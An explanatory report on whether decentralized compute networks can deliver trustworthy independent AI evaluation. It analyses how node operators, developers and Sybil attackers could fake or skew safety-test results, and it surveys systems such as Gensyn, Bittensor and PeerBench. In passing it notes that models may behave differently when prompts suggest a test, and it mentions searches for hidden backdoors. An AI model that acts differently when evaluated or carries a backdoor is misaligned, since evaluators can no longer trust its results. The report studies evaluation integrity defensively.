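# Can decentralized compute networks provide trustworthy third-party AI evaluation?

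## What is third-party AI evaluation, and what would a decentralized version look like?

Third-party AI evaluation is testing of an AI model that someone other than its developer designs, runs or reports. Specialist firms, academic groups and government institutes do this work today, on their own computers or through access that the developer grants. A decentralized version would move some of it to a decentralized compute network, a system of many separately owned machines that run computing jobs for others. The person or firm that controls a machine, called its node operator, may be paid or may volunteer. Other members often know the operator only by a cryptographic key. The difficulty is giving outsiders good reason to believe results from strangers' machines.

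Some definitions of third-party AI evaluation include evaluation by the developer's contractors. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses a narrower definition. It classes in-house evaluation as first-party and evaluation by contractors as second-party, and reserves "third-party" for evaluators with no tie to the developer.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation consists of a model, a set of test items, the code that gives the items to the model, a rule for scoring the answers, and a report. Choices at every stage can change the result. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the international network of government AI institutes, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different abilities, for instance because one stores the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory (quantization). The code sets the prompt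 format and how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. Multiple-choice items are easy to score, but open-ended answers need a written rubric. A second language model often applies the rubric as a judge, in which case the guide asks evaluators to compare the judge's marks with human marks on a sample.

An evaluation report needs more than a headline percentage. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings, because nobody can interpret or repeat the run later without them. ISED, Canada's industry department, gives similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which treats replication by other evaluators as one purpose of disclosure. But NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge in *Towards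 Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### Why a developer's own results are not enough

When a developer publishes a score for a model whose parameters, or weights, it keeps private, readers mostly have to trust the score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dishonest developer could make up the model's outputs or the average over them.

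A developer can also mislead without making up results. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported strong results on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

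Contamination, in which test questions reach a model's training data, can inflate a score even when no one intends it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly inferred hidden answers from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, in 57 percent of cases, well above chance. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that even careful self-evaluation has a structural problem, because the evaluator and the evaluated are the same entity, and compares it to financial auditing, where companies cannot audit their own statements.

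Outside evaluation helps only if the evaluator is free to displease the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers who share non-public information with assessors usually do so under custom contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI evaluators, said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in" (Khari Johnson of CalMatters in Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All*).

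### Paid markets, volunteers and membership

The machines could come from volunteer computing networks, where people donate idle processor time, or from paid compute markets, where owners sell it. BOINC, the standard volunteer platform, has drawn on more than 5 million computers for scientific work, according to *SwarmHarness* (2026). Petals, another volunteer project, spread a 176-billion-parameter language model over consumer graphics cards, with more than 800 machines at its peak. Golem, an early paid market, has processed more than a million tasks.

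Volunteers as well as paid operators may have a motive to cheat in an evaluation, because it ends in a public verdict on somebody's model. A developer, a competitor or a fan may care about that verdict far more than about any fee. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), which proposes a paid market for inference (running an already trained model), argues instead that volunteers have no motive to cheat, whereas a paid operator gains by cutting corners.

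Networks also differ in whom they admit. A permissionless network lets anyone join, while a permissioned one identifies and approves members before they join. Operators in Lin and Zhang's market have to pass a test of what their machine can do, but they identify themselves only by keys, which they can generate at will. One party could therefore join under many identities to gain more influence than it should have, which is known as a Sybil attack.

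PeerBench, a community-run benchmark that Wohnig and colleagues propose and have prototyped, leans towards permissioned membership. Participants register with credentials such as an institutional email address, and those who write or review tests deposit money that the platform can confiscate for misconduct. A central server authenticates uploads, schedules reviews and publishes the rankings. Control of the platform is therefore much less decentralized than the writing and reviewing of tests.

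### The case for decentralizing

The best argument for decentralizing is that an evaluator's independence depends partly on who controls the infrastructure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work free of undue influence from the developer and from whoever supplies the computers, funding and model access. In the twelve African evaluation projects it examined, evaluators who designed a test but did not control its infrastructure had at most partial independence. In a 2025 joint exercise of the government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any model itself. A network that rents machines to anyone would let such a team run its own test without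 asking a developer or a richer government for computing time.

The most obvious reason to use a decentralized network for evaluation is lower cost. BeeNet, a live early version of Lin and Zhang's market, charges the equivalent of 8 US cents per million output tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. At that price, a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each would cost about 8 cents. The market suits models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and Lin and Zhang list evaluation work, which calls a model repeatedly, among its first uses. The saving is much less certain for the largest models.

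Packaging a test so that an unknown machine can run it also makes the test reproducible. Other operators can run it too, and a sceptic can pay for another run instead of arguing about the published one.

Decentralization could also prevent an interested party from controlling evaluations by influencing a single organization. Independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Private benchmarks reduce contamination, but Wohnig and colleagues object that they leave access, updates and scoring to one curator. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) propose replacing what they call vendors' honor systems with scores locked on a blockchain. *TRUST* (2026) contains a similar plan for a tamper-proof leaderboard.

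How far a network delivers this depends on its design. Lin and Zhang expect one operator to hold several of the central roles in their market at first and to hand them over later. Until then, the market has a central operator that somebody could pressure.

### Three jobs for a network

What strangers' machines could contribute depends on how much of the model a tester can get hold of.

A decentralized network is best suited to rerunning tests on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The operator needs nothing from the developer, and any other operator can repeat the work.

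Querying a closed model from many accounts would require node operators to contribute accounts and locations but hardly any computing power, because the model runs only on the developer's service. Most outsiders have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. Operators also could not be sure which version of the model they were testing. Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford, whose talk FAR.AI summarizes in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, noted that a company may switch between versions, serve compressed copies at busy times or update a model silently, and that users have no reliable way to tell. The test questions also reach the model's owner in plain text, a problem that *Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out to solve.

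Testing protected weights requires access to more than a closed model's inputs and outputs. Evaluators with deeper access can read the model's internal activity or search for hidden backdoors (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*), but giving them this access remotely also exposes the model to theft and manipulation. *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case in which an outside evaluator received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights in order to keep a benchmark private. Developers who refuse that to an evaluator they know are unlikely to send the weights to a stranger without a safeguard such as a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer meant to hide its contents from the machine's owner. Named auditors and government institutes negotiate their access instead.

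### A 1,000-question test on unknown machines

Suppose a research group wants to know how often an open-weight model gives dangerous help. It writes 1,000 questions that a safe model should refuse, keeps them unpublished, fixes the code and the scoring rule, and sends the job to machines it knows nothing about. It wants back the share of questions on which the model complied. An operator could cheat in several ways:

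- Run a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the stated one and pocket the saving.
- Skip some of the questions. In a safety test the filler is easy to write, because a stock refusal looks exactly like good behavior. If the real model would comply with 80 of the 1,000 requests, an operator who runs a random half and types refusals for the rest will report about 40.
- Leave the model switched off and invent a score.
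- Run everything correctly but copy the questions, then publish them or sell them to a developer, whose next model can train on them.

The first three are the ordinary shortcuts of any inference market, and Lin and Zhang design their penalties around them. They assume that an operator who cheats on a job gains at most the fee for that job. At BeeNet's prices, the operator earns 5.6 cents for a million tokens, which is roughly this entire test. Answering the questions one at a time would use about 7.8 cents of electricity on Lin and Zhang's assumptions, so an honest operator makes money only by processing many at once. A developer who fears a bad safety result could easily afford to offer a thousand times the fee. Penalties that deter corner-cutting in routine work may therefore be far too small for evaluation, where the score is worth money to someone.

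Honest operators can also return wrong answers. NAAIMES lists quantization, software bugs and misconfigured prompt templates among the causes, and advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's reported scores or with other published evaluations. Using the developer's scores as a reference is a problem when the evaluation is meant to check those scores.

### What a reader has to trust

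Someone who reads in the group's report that the model complied with 4 percent of dangerous requests has to trust five things:

1. The machines tested the stated model.
2. They ran the stated test, with all its questions and settings.
3. The report gives the score completely and unaltered.
4. Everyone involved kept the secrets, whether unpublished questions or private weights.
5. The test measures what it claims to measure.

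Verifiable computation lets someone check that a program ran correctly without trusting whoever ran it. It can show that a particular model's weights processed particular test questions, and that the scoring rule turns the answers into the published score. According to FAR.AI's report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), participants in a May 2026 meeting of researchers and engineers thought current methods made it technically tractable to prove which version of a model is running.

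Complete reporting requires more than valid proofs, because a group could run the test ten times, prove every run and publish only the most flattering one. PeerBench guards against a related trick by making contributors commit to a test and its scoring function before any model receives the test, so they cannot swap either afterwards.

Keeping the questions secret is largely a separate problem from checking the answers. An operator can copy the questions and still compute every answer correctly, so the check won't detect the copying.

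Checking the computation cannot show whether a test measures what it claims to measure, which researchers call construct validity. For example, according to Wohnig and colleagues, the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard questions, kept only items that five chosen models had all failed. This biases the scores against those five models and in favor of new ones, and running the exam correctly reproduces the bias. NAAIMES adds that models may behave differently when cues in a prompt suggest a test. The group's 1,000 questions could also be so blunt that almost any model refuses them, while a lightly disguised request would get through. The resulting score would then be a poor guide to how safe the model is, even if a thousand machines reproduced it exactly.

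## Which decentralized evaluation systems exist today?

Few decentralized evaluation systems are in use, apart from public leaderboards where visitors vote for the better of two answers. One is Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to supply AI services and to score each other's work. The company Gensyn has two products in use, software for repeatable model runs and a betting platform called Delphi, where AI models settle the bets. Gensyn's evaluation system, Judge, reached a test network, and PeerBench has a public prototype. TRUST and PoQ-Judge are research designs with experimental results.

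### Volunteer computing as a precedent

Volunteer computing projects had to deal with false results long before language models existed. Projects on BOINC usually send the same job to two or more volunteers and accept a result only when enough of the returned results match. The scientists who run a project write the jobs and the rule for comparing results, while volunteers supply the machines and pay for the electricity.

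This method at least doubles the work, so the 1,000-question test would need at least 2,000 answers. It is good at catching faulty machines and cheats with a single machine, because they rarely produce the same wrong result as another machine. It is weaker against a cheat with many machines. If one person controls 5 percent of the machines and returns the same false result from all of them, two machines picked at random will both belong to that person about once in 400 jobs.

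On a safety test, unrelated cheats can also agree by accident. If two operators each submit a stock refusal without running the model, both will receive the score "refused". Comparing the full text would catch them more often than comparing the scores.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, combines many simulations of the same protein statistically, so one false result does less damage than it would in a job with a single answer. An average test score has some of the same protection, unless one operator supplies a large share of the answers.

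Comparing copies works only if honest machines return the same result. *Introducing REE* (Ortega, Decker and Boneville) explains why machines running language models often don't. Graphics cards do many calculations at once in no fixed order, which causes tiny numerical differences. These can build up during a run until two honest machines produce completely different text.

### Gensyn's execution receipts

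Gensyn released its Reproducible Execution Environment (REE) in March 2026. REE fixes the order of the calculations so that the same model, prompt and settings give exactly the same output on any supported hardware. It works with open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters, according to Gensyn's documentation.

Each run also produces a receipt, a file that records the model and its exact version, the prompt, the settings and the output. The receipt ties these together with hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever the underlying data change. Anyone who has the receipt can check it in two ways:

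- **Validation** recomputes the fingerprints from the contents of the receipt, without running the model. It catches accidental damage and careless editing. Somebody who invented an answer and computed matching fingerprints would still pass.
- **Verification** runs the whole job again and compares the new output with the recorded one. This would expose an invented answer, but the person checking needs suitable hardware and has to repeat the work.

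Gensyn acknowledges that its receipts have limits. According to Ortega and colleagues, a receipt does not show whether the prompt was truthful, the model is correct or a benchmark was well designed. If the model used an outside tool, such as a web search, the receipt also does not prove that the tool returned accurate data.

Each receipt also contains the prompt in plain text, so a research group that published receipts for its 1,000 secret test questions would reveal the questions.

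A receipt from an earlier version of REE may fail verification under the current one, and Gensyn advises people to check old receipts with the version that produced them. Some of REE's components are proprietary and come from Gensyn's servers, so anyone who reruns a job to check it still relies on Gensyn's code.

### From Judge to betting markets

Judge applies the same approach to language models that grade other models' answers. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* argues that nobody can reliably reproduce a closed grader's decisions, so Judge runs the grading model on Gensyn's reproducible software. Several operators run the same job. If their results differ, the Verde protocol finds the exact calculation where they diverge, so that a referee can settle the dispute with little computation.

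Gensyn added Judge to its public test network in August 2025. It was first used in a game where AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence was revealed step by step. Early correct bets paid more than late ones, and Judge decided which answer won. The models came from RL Swarm, a shared training project that Gensyn no longer actively maintains. Gensyn named benchmarks and peer review as further uses, but its current documentation does not list Judge among its tools.

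The first version of Delphi, which opened on the test network in December 2025, was closer to model evaluation. Users bet test tokens on which open-weight models would do best on a benchmark. Gensyn's *What is Delphi?* describes the market price as a sign of how much a wider community trusts each model. Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi* described checking the scores through Verde as "coming soon".

Gensyn relaunched Delphi in April 2026 as a platform for bets on any topic. AI models had competed against each other on the earlier version, and now they judge the bets. Gensyn's chief executive, Ben Fielding, said that nobody can change the judge model's weights after a market's creator has chosen the model, and that anyone can rerun its reasoning, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*.

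Gensyn's *Settling a Market* describes a process that still depends heavily on the market's creator, who chooses the judge model and writes its prompt in advance. After trading closes, the creator has 24 hours to run the model, paste its output into a form and select the outcome it indicates. The creator earns 1.5 percent of the trading volume for this and may also hold a bet on the outcome.

A receipt exists only if the creator chose a verifiable model instead of a cloud-hosted one. Verifiable models have no internet access, so the creator has to collect the relevant data and add them to the prompt. The receipt can show that the model reached its conclusion from those data, but not that the creator copied them faithfully. Anyone can read the prompt and output after settlement, but the guide includes no step for disputing the outcome before winners collect their money.

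### How Bittensor combines scores

Bittensor relies on validators' judgments of quality where Gensyn relies on repeating the computation. The network consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe four roles:

- A subnet's creator defines the task and how to score it.
- Miners do the task, for example by answering prompts.
- Validators send miners work and score the results.
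- Delegators lock up tokens behind validators they trust and share their earnings.

Each subnet funds this work with newly issued tokens, of which 41 percent go to miners, 41 percent to validators and their delegators, and 18 percent to the subnet's creator.

A validator's influence depends on its stake, meaning the tokens that it and its delegators have locked up. About every 360 blocks of the blockchain, the network combines the validators' scores in three steps:

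1. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded. This becomes the cap.
2. It cuts every score above the cap down to the cap.
3. It multiplies each remaining score by the validator's share of the stake and adds up the results. The miner's payment is proportional to this total.

Suppose three validators hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of the stake. The largest gives a miner 0.2 and the other two give it 0.9. Validators with only 40 percent of the stake support a score of 0.9, so the cap and the miner's total are both 0.2. If the largest validator gives 0.9 and the others give 0.2, the cap is 0.9 and the total is 0.62. The rule stops validators with a minority of the stake from inflating a score, but a single validator with most of the stake can inflate or deflate one.

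Validators also earn more when their scores stay close to the stake-weighted consensus. This discourages careless or corrupt scoring as long as the consensus is right. But a validator who notices something the others missed may lose money by reporting it.

### Who holds the stake

In practice, a small number of participants hold most of the stake. Lui and Sun collected about 6.7 million daily records covering 121,567 wallets (accounts) in 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held a majority of the stake.

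Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. A new subnet for AI evaluation would start small, so it would probably be among the easiest to capture.

Rewards correlated more strongly with stake than with performance. Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95, while among miners, the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.10 to 0.30. However, the miners' performance figure comes from the validators' scores, so it is not an independent measure of quality.

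The findings have two other limits. Both researchers work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, and their data end the day before a February 2025 upgrade that changed how Bittensor values its subnets. The researchers expected the upgrade to affect concentration.

Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their simulations, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2 percent to about 20 percent. These percentages are of wallets, not people, and a large holder could keep much of its influence by splitting its tokens among many wallets, each below the cap.

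### Validators who copy each other

Scoring miners properly costs money, and Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes validators who avoid the cost by reading the public table of scores and submitting something similar without testing anyone. This works very well because the network rewards agreement. Bittensor acknowledges in *Weight Copying* that copiers often earn more than honest validators while spending much less, and that fewer validators then check the miners' work.

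New validators have a particular reason to copy weights. Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that they need good returns to attract delegators, but they need stake to get good returns. Copying gives them a respectable record from the start.

Bittensor's main remedy for score copying is to hide new scores for a set time. Validators commit to their scores in encrypted form and reveal them later, so copiers can use only old scores. A second remedy changes the reward formula to make copying less profitable.

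Temporarily hiding scores deters copying only if the correct scores change during the delay. It is reasonable to expect that when miners keep competing to improve, but an open-weight model's weights do not change after release. If validators scored such a model on a fixed test, last week's scores would still be correct, so a copier would lose little by waiting.

Copying would do more harm in an evaluation than in an ordinary service market, because ten matching scores that look like independent tests may come from one test and nine copies. Lui and Sun's examples of subnet tasks are text prompts, translation and storage. A subnet's creator can set any task, including safety testing, but the verdicts would go through the same stake-weighted scoring.

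### Peer-reviewed tests in PeerBench

PeerBench tries to control quality by having participants review the tests as well as the models. A contributor writes a private test and a program to score it, sends the questions to the registered models and records their answers. Developers provide access to their models, so the contributor does not need to run them. At least three reviewers then rate the test on a scale from −1 to 2.

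Tests with higher ratings count for more in a model's final score. Wohnig and colleagues suggest weighting each test by 0.7 times its average rating plus up to 0.6 for the contributor's reputation, for a maximum weight of 2. A test that reviewers rate at 0 could still get a weight of 0.6 if its contributor had a high enough reputation. They describe the formula as open to change.

While each test is still secret, reviewers check a small random part of it, shown as an image or in another form that is hard to copy. They also rerun the scoring to confirm that the results match the contributor's logs. After retiring a test, the platform publishes all of it with the models' answers, so anyone can look for mistakes or signs of favoritism.

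PeerBench could have the same copying problem as Bittensor. A reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, and reviewers can see the ratings others have already given to the same test. The easiest way to build a good reputation may therefore be to wait for others to rate a test and then copy their ratings.

The fairest comparison would test all models at once on new questions and then discard the questions, but developers would have to wait for the next round to test a new model. The prototype therefore scores new models immediately, which allows contamination if the developer's earlier model has already received the questions. Wohnig and colleagues expect the score to become fair once the platform has retired those questions, but they report no trial results.

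### TRUST and the auditing of reasoning

*TRUST*, published in April 2026, proposes a way to check a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. In its opening example, two models calculate a patient's stroke-risk score. Both correctly arrive at 2, so a test of the final answer alone would pass both. But one model confuses the patient's age with his weight, skips a rule, and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test when the clinical note states it directly.

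The proposed network would split the reasoning into small pieces and send each piece to several auditors. Programs would check calculations, language models would check ordinary steps, and human experts would check the hardest ones. Each auditor would see only fragments, which would make it harder to copy a developer's full reasoning. Auditors would commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's, and those who performed badly could lose part of their deposit.

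In experiments across several models and benchmarks, the system reached 72.4 percent accuracy, between 4 and 18 percent better than the alternatives. It also held up when 20 percent of the participants were corrupt, and its mathematical guarantee covers 30 percent. However, it was still wrong in more than one case in four, which is a high error rate for safety verdicts.

Before the auditors vote, the model's provider submits the reasoning, so an audit of a closed model covers only what its provider chooses to send. GPT-4 or another trained model then sorts the reasoning into levels. If that model misreads or omits a step, the auditors may never see the error, no matter how many there are.

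### PoQ-Judge and cheap grading

A network that pays operators for good answers has to grade a great many of them, usually without a correct answer for comparison. *PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents three small models trained to do this. The largest has 184 million parameters and grades an answer in about 15 milliseconds. All five researchers work at DGrid AI.

On 300 test answers, the largest judge's grades had an overall correlation of 0.747 with a stand-in for true quality. The correlation was 0.830 for question answering but only 0.199 for summaries. Tian and colleagues attribute the low correlation for summaries mainly to their measure of quality, which counts words shared with a reference text and so may undervalue a good summary that uses different words. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the experiment can't show whether the judge grades summaries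 well.

The judges learned from grades from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. A network that uses these judges would therefore spread the grading over many machines but still reflect the preferences of one company's models.

PoQ-Judge grades how good an answer is without checking where it came from, so a pasted refusal could score as well as a genuine one. It could help a network detect poor service, but it would do little to stop somebody from faking a safety result.

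### Who controls and uses these systems

The machines are often the most decentralized part of these systems. In several systems, one person or organization still chooses the test or supplies the material.

| System | Status | Who chooses the test or task | Who pays | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOINC | Running | The research project | The project pays for servers, volunteers for electricity | Volunteers |
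| Judge | Launched on a test network | Gensyn, in the first game | No real money on the test network | Several operators, by design |
| Delphi | Running | The market's creator | Traders, through a fee to the creator | The market's creator runs the judge model |
| Bittensor | Running | The subnet's creator | The network, in new tokens | Miners and validators, who can be anonymous |
| PeerBench | Prototype | Contributors, with peer review | Confiscated deposits and possibly developers' fees | Contributors and reviewers |
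| TRUST | Proposal with experiments | The model's provider submits the reasoning | The network rewards accurate auditors | Programs, language models and human experts |
| PoQ-Judge | Research design with experiments | Users, through their own queries | The network pays according to the grades | Operators who answer and operators who grade |

No AI developer, regulator or government institute is known to have relied on an evaluation from any of these systems. Scientists rely on results from BOINC, but those results are not evaluations of AI models.

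In December 2025, Gensyn reported more than 165,000 users and 2 million trained models on its test network, according to AAP's *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar*. These figures measure participation and training, not the use of evaluations.

Delphi comes closest to having outsiders rely on its evaluations. According to Gensyn's documentation, its traders now use USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar, so an AI judge's output can decide who receives real money. However, the traders rely on the judge to answer the market's question, and nobody has to accept its verdict on whether an AI model is safe.

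## Can one attacker pose as many independent evaluators?

In a permissionless network, one attacker can easily pose as many independent evaluators because new keys cost almost nothing. This is called a Sybil attack, and it undermines any system that treats agreement among several operators as evidence that a result is right.

### Douceur's argument

The standard analysis of this problem is Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which models a network whose participants know each other only through messages. The model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can block anybody else, and nobody can break standard cryptography. Honest participants present one identity each, while dishonest ones may present several.

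A participant can learn that two identities belong to different parties from a trusted agency, from its own tests or from other participants. Douceur asked how far a network could get without the agency. A test can tell two parties apart only if it demands something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. He proved four limits:

- An attacker with 500 times the resources of the weakest machine that the network admits can pass as 500 participants.
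- If the tests happen at different times, one machine can take them one after another under new names, without limit.
- If a newcomer needs a fixed number of members to vouch for it, an attacker who already has that many identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If members run their tests at different times, even the weakest machine can present a new name to one group of vouchers after another. With 100 honest members and a rule of five vouchers, it can collect 20 identities.

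To rule out the attack, participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone else at the same time, and each identity would need more participants vouching for it than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. A network can still make identities expensive, but a richer attacker can then buy more of them.

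Some networks implicitly depend on an identity authority. Douceur describes a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organization that allocates them. PeerBench's use of institutional email addresses similarly relies on universities and companies to give each person only one. Researchers have often returned to authorities for lack of anything better. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of 90 papers mentioning the problem either recommended certification or offered no solution.

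### The developer can run nodes too

The problem is worse for evaluation than for ordinary computing jobs, because the developer of the tested model has a strong interest in the result and can freely join a permissionless network. Developers also tend to have far more computing power than a hobbyist with one graphics card, which is the inequality that Douceur's first limit describes. A competitor could also pose as many evaluators to make a good model look bad.

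A developer could also run its nodes honestly for months, build up a good record on other people's models, and cheat only when its own model comes up. It would recognize its own model because an operator has to load an open-weight model to test it.

### Seven nodes drawn at random

Suppose a network has 100 honest nodes, each with a different owner, and draws seven different identities at random to run a test. If an attacker adds 25 identities of its own before the draw, it holds 25 of the 125. The chance that it gets all seven places is 25/125 × 24/124 × 23/123 and so on down to 19/119, or about 0.0006 percent. The chance that it gets a majority is the sum of the chances of getting four, five, six or seven places.

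| Identities the attacker adds | Chance of a majority | Chance of all seven places | Chance of at least one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3% | 0.0006% | 80% |
| 67 | 29% | 0.14% | 97% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.7% | 99% |

If the network could draw the same identity twice, the attacker's chances of getting all seven places would be slightly higher, at about 0.001, 0.17 and 0.8 percent.

The effect of winning a majority depends on how the network uses its panels. In the test of 1,000 dangerous requests, suppose the model really complies with 80, a new panel of seven votes on each answer, and the attacker's nodes always vote "refused". With 67 false identities, the attacker would win the vote on about 29 percent of the answers, and the network would report about 57 compliant answers instead of 80.

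If one panel handles the whole test, an attacker controls either the entire result or none of it. Even a 3 percent chance of controlling that panel is too high if a developer may abandon an unwelcome evaluation and commission another, because in 24 attempts the developer would more likely than not control a panel at least once.

Larger panels reduce the attacker's chance of winning a majority only if it holds less than half of the identities. If it holds exactly half, its chance is 50 percent for any odd number of seats, and if it holds more than half, a larger panel increases its chance.

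### When one honest checker is enough

A network can also reject a result if any of the seven checkers shows that it is wrong. The attacker then needs all seven places. With 100 false identities, its chance of success falls from 50 percent to 0.7 percent, and with 25 it falls by a factor of nearly 5,000.

This rule works only if somebody can settle an objection objectively. An attacker with 25 identities would have at least one place on 80 percent of the panels, so if an unsupported objection were enough to reject a result, the attacker could block most evaluations it disliked. The honest checker also has to do the checking and have access to everything needed to find the mistake.

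Rerunning an open-weight model can settle whether it produced a claimed answer, provided that the software gives the same output every time. But deciding whether the answer amounts to dangerous help often takes judgment, and a network that decides such questions by majority vote faces the much worse odds in the table. The network could use the one-honest-checker rule to establish what the model wrote, and leave the grading to people whose identities and interests are known.

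### Stake and the Ukraine minerals vote

A network can require operators to lock up money as stake and weight each operator's vote by its deposit. An attacker then gains no influence by splitting its deposit among a hundred identities. But this rule shuts out people who have no money to lock up, which may include the university groups and civil-society organizations most willing to publish an unwelcome result. A rich attacker can still buy more influence, and it gets its deposit back unless somebody establishes that it cheated.

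Polymarket, a platform for betting on real-world events, shows how such a vote can go wrong. It settles disputed bets through UMA, a separate system whose token holders vote on the outcome. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the procedure. Somebody proposes an outcome and backs it with a deposit. The outcome stands if nobody disputes it within a set period of two hours to two days. About 1.5 percent of proposals are disputed. Token holders then vote in secret, reveal their votes later and lose part of their stake if they voted "incorrectly". The designers intended that controlling the vote would cost more than anyone could gain from it.

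In March 2025, a prediction market had about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April. The implied chance of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 percent within about a day, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025), although Ukraine had not agreed to the deal. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classify the case as a security failure in which somebody proposed "yes" too early and the settlement process upheld it despite challenges.

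It is less certain how much of the vote one person controlled. ForkLog cited a journalist's social-media post saying that a large holder had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all the votes, through three accounts. That isn't a majority, so other holders must also have voted "yes". *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identified one "yes" voter with about 1.3 million tokens, but found no sign that anybody had made a large profit.

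Polymarket acknowledged that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. But CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reported that Polymarket paid no refunds and defended the voting process.

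The other voters may have had a reason to follow a large holder. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, points out that voters who expect a penalty for being in the minority will try to predict the majority. Usually the truth is the easiest thing to predict, but fear of a large holder can change that. UMA keeps votes secret until everyone has voted, so voters would have to learn a large holder's intentions some other way. They could do so in the online chatroom where, according to Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025), they argue over outcomes.

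Large token holders can sway UMA's votes. When *SoK* appeared, five wallets controlled 45.6 percent of the votes and 13 controlled more than 65 percent, enough to pass any outcome. In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal found that the ten largest wallets had cast more than half of the votes in most disputed markets, according to The Defiant.

Liu and colleagues trace the weakness to the lack of any check on the vote. UMA treats the winning answer as correct, so a successful attacker keeps its stake and the honest minority pays the penalty. They propose letting anyone who posts a deposit appeal to a more trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stake of those who voted wrongly. The reviewer would be a central authority, although it would seldom have to act. Of 3,323 past UMA disputes, 54 percent ended with a finding that someone had proposed an answer too early.

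Even a trusted reviewer needs a question with a definite answer. Liu and colleagues mention a dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a "suit", and note that confiscating stake makes little sense when no single answer is correct. Many safety judgments are more like that dispute than like the question of whether an agreement was signed.

### Computational puzzles

A puzzle requires processor time for each identity. In Douceur's version, the network sends out a random number, and the newcomer has to find text to put before and after it so that the hash of the combined text ends in a given number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but checking a solution takes a single calculation. Puzzles exclude people with weak machines or expensive electricity.

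A patient attacker can solve entry puzzles one at a time unless the network makes everyone solve them at once. The network can instead keep issuing new puzzles, but honest operators then have less computing power for evaluations. A rich attacker can get past either defense by using more machines. Douceur cites earlier proposals to use puzzles in peer-to-peer networks, but argues that a well-equipped attacker could still do serious harm, especially where controlling a small part of the system is enough.

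Lin and Zhang's inference market requires operators to pass a performance test, which could have a similar weakness. If the market tests identities at different times, one fast machine could pass the test for several of them.

### Reputation and the OpenCLAW-Nexus experiment

In a reputation system, new identities start with little influence and gain more as their results hold up, so building influence takes time and honest work. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, including a specialist who joins to evaluate one model.

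*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on 1,000 machines in nine cloud regions. The machines jointly trained an image classifier and voted on whether to accept each updated version. A node's reputation determines the weight of its vote, and an update needs 67 percent of the total weight to pass. Reputation is α/(α+β), where α counts the node's successes and β its failures. Both start at 1, so a new node's reputation is 0.5. After each round, the system reduces both counts by 5 percent, then adds 1 to α if the node succeeded or to β if it failed.

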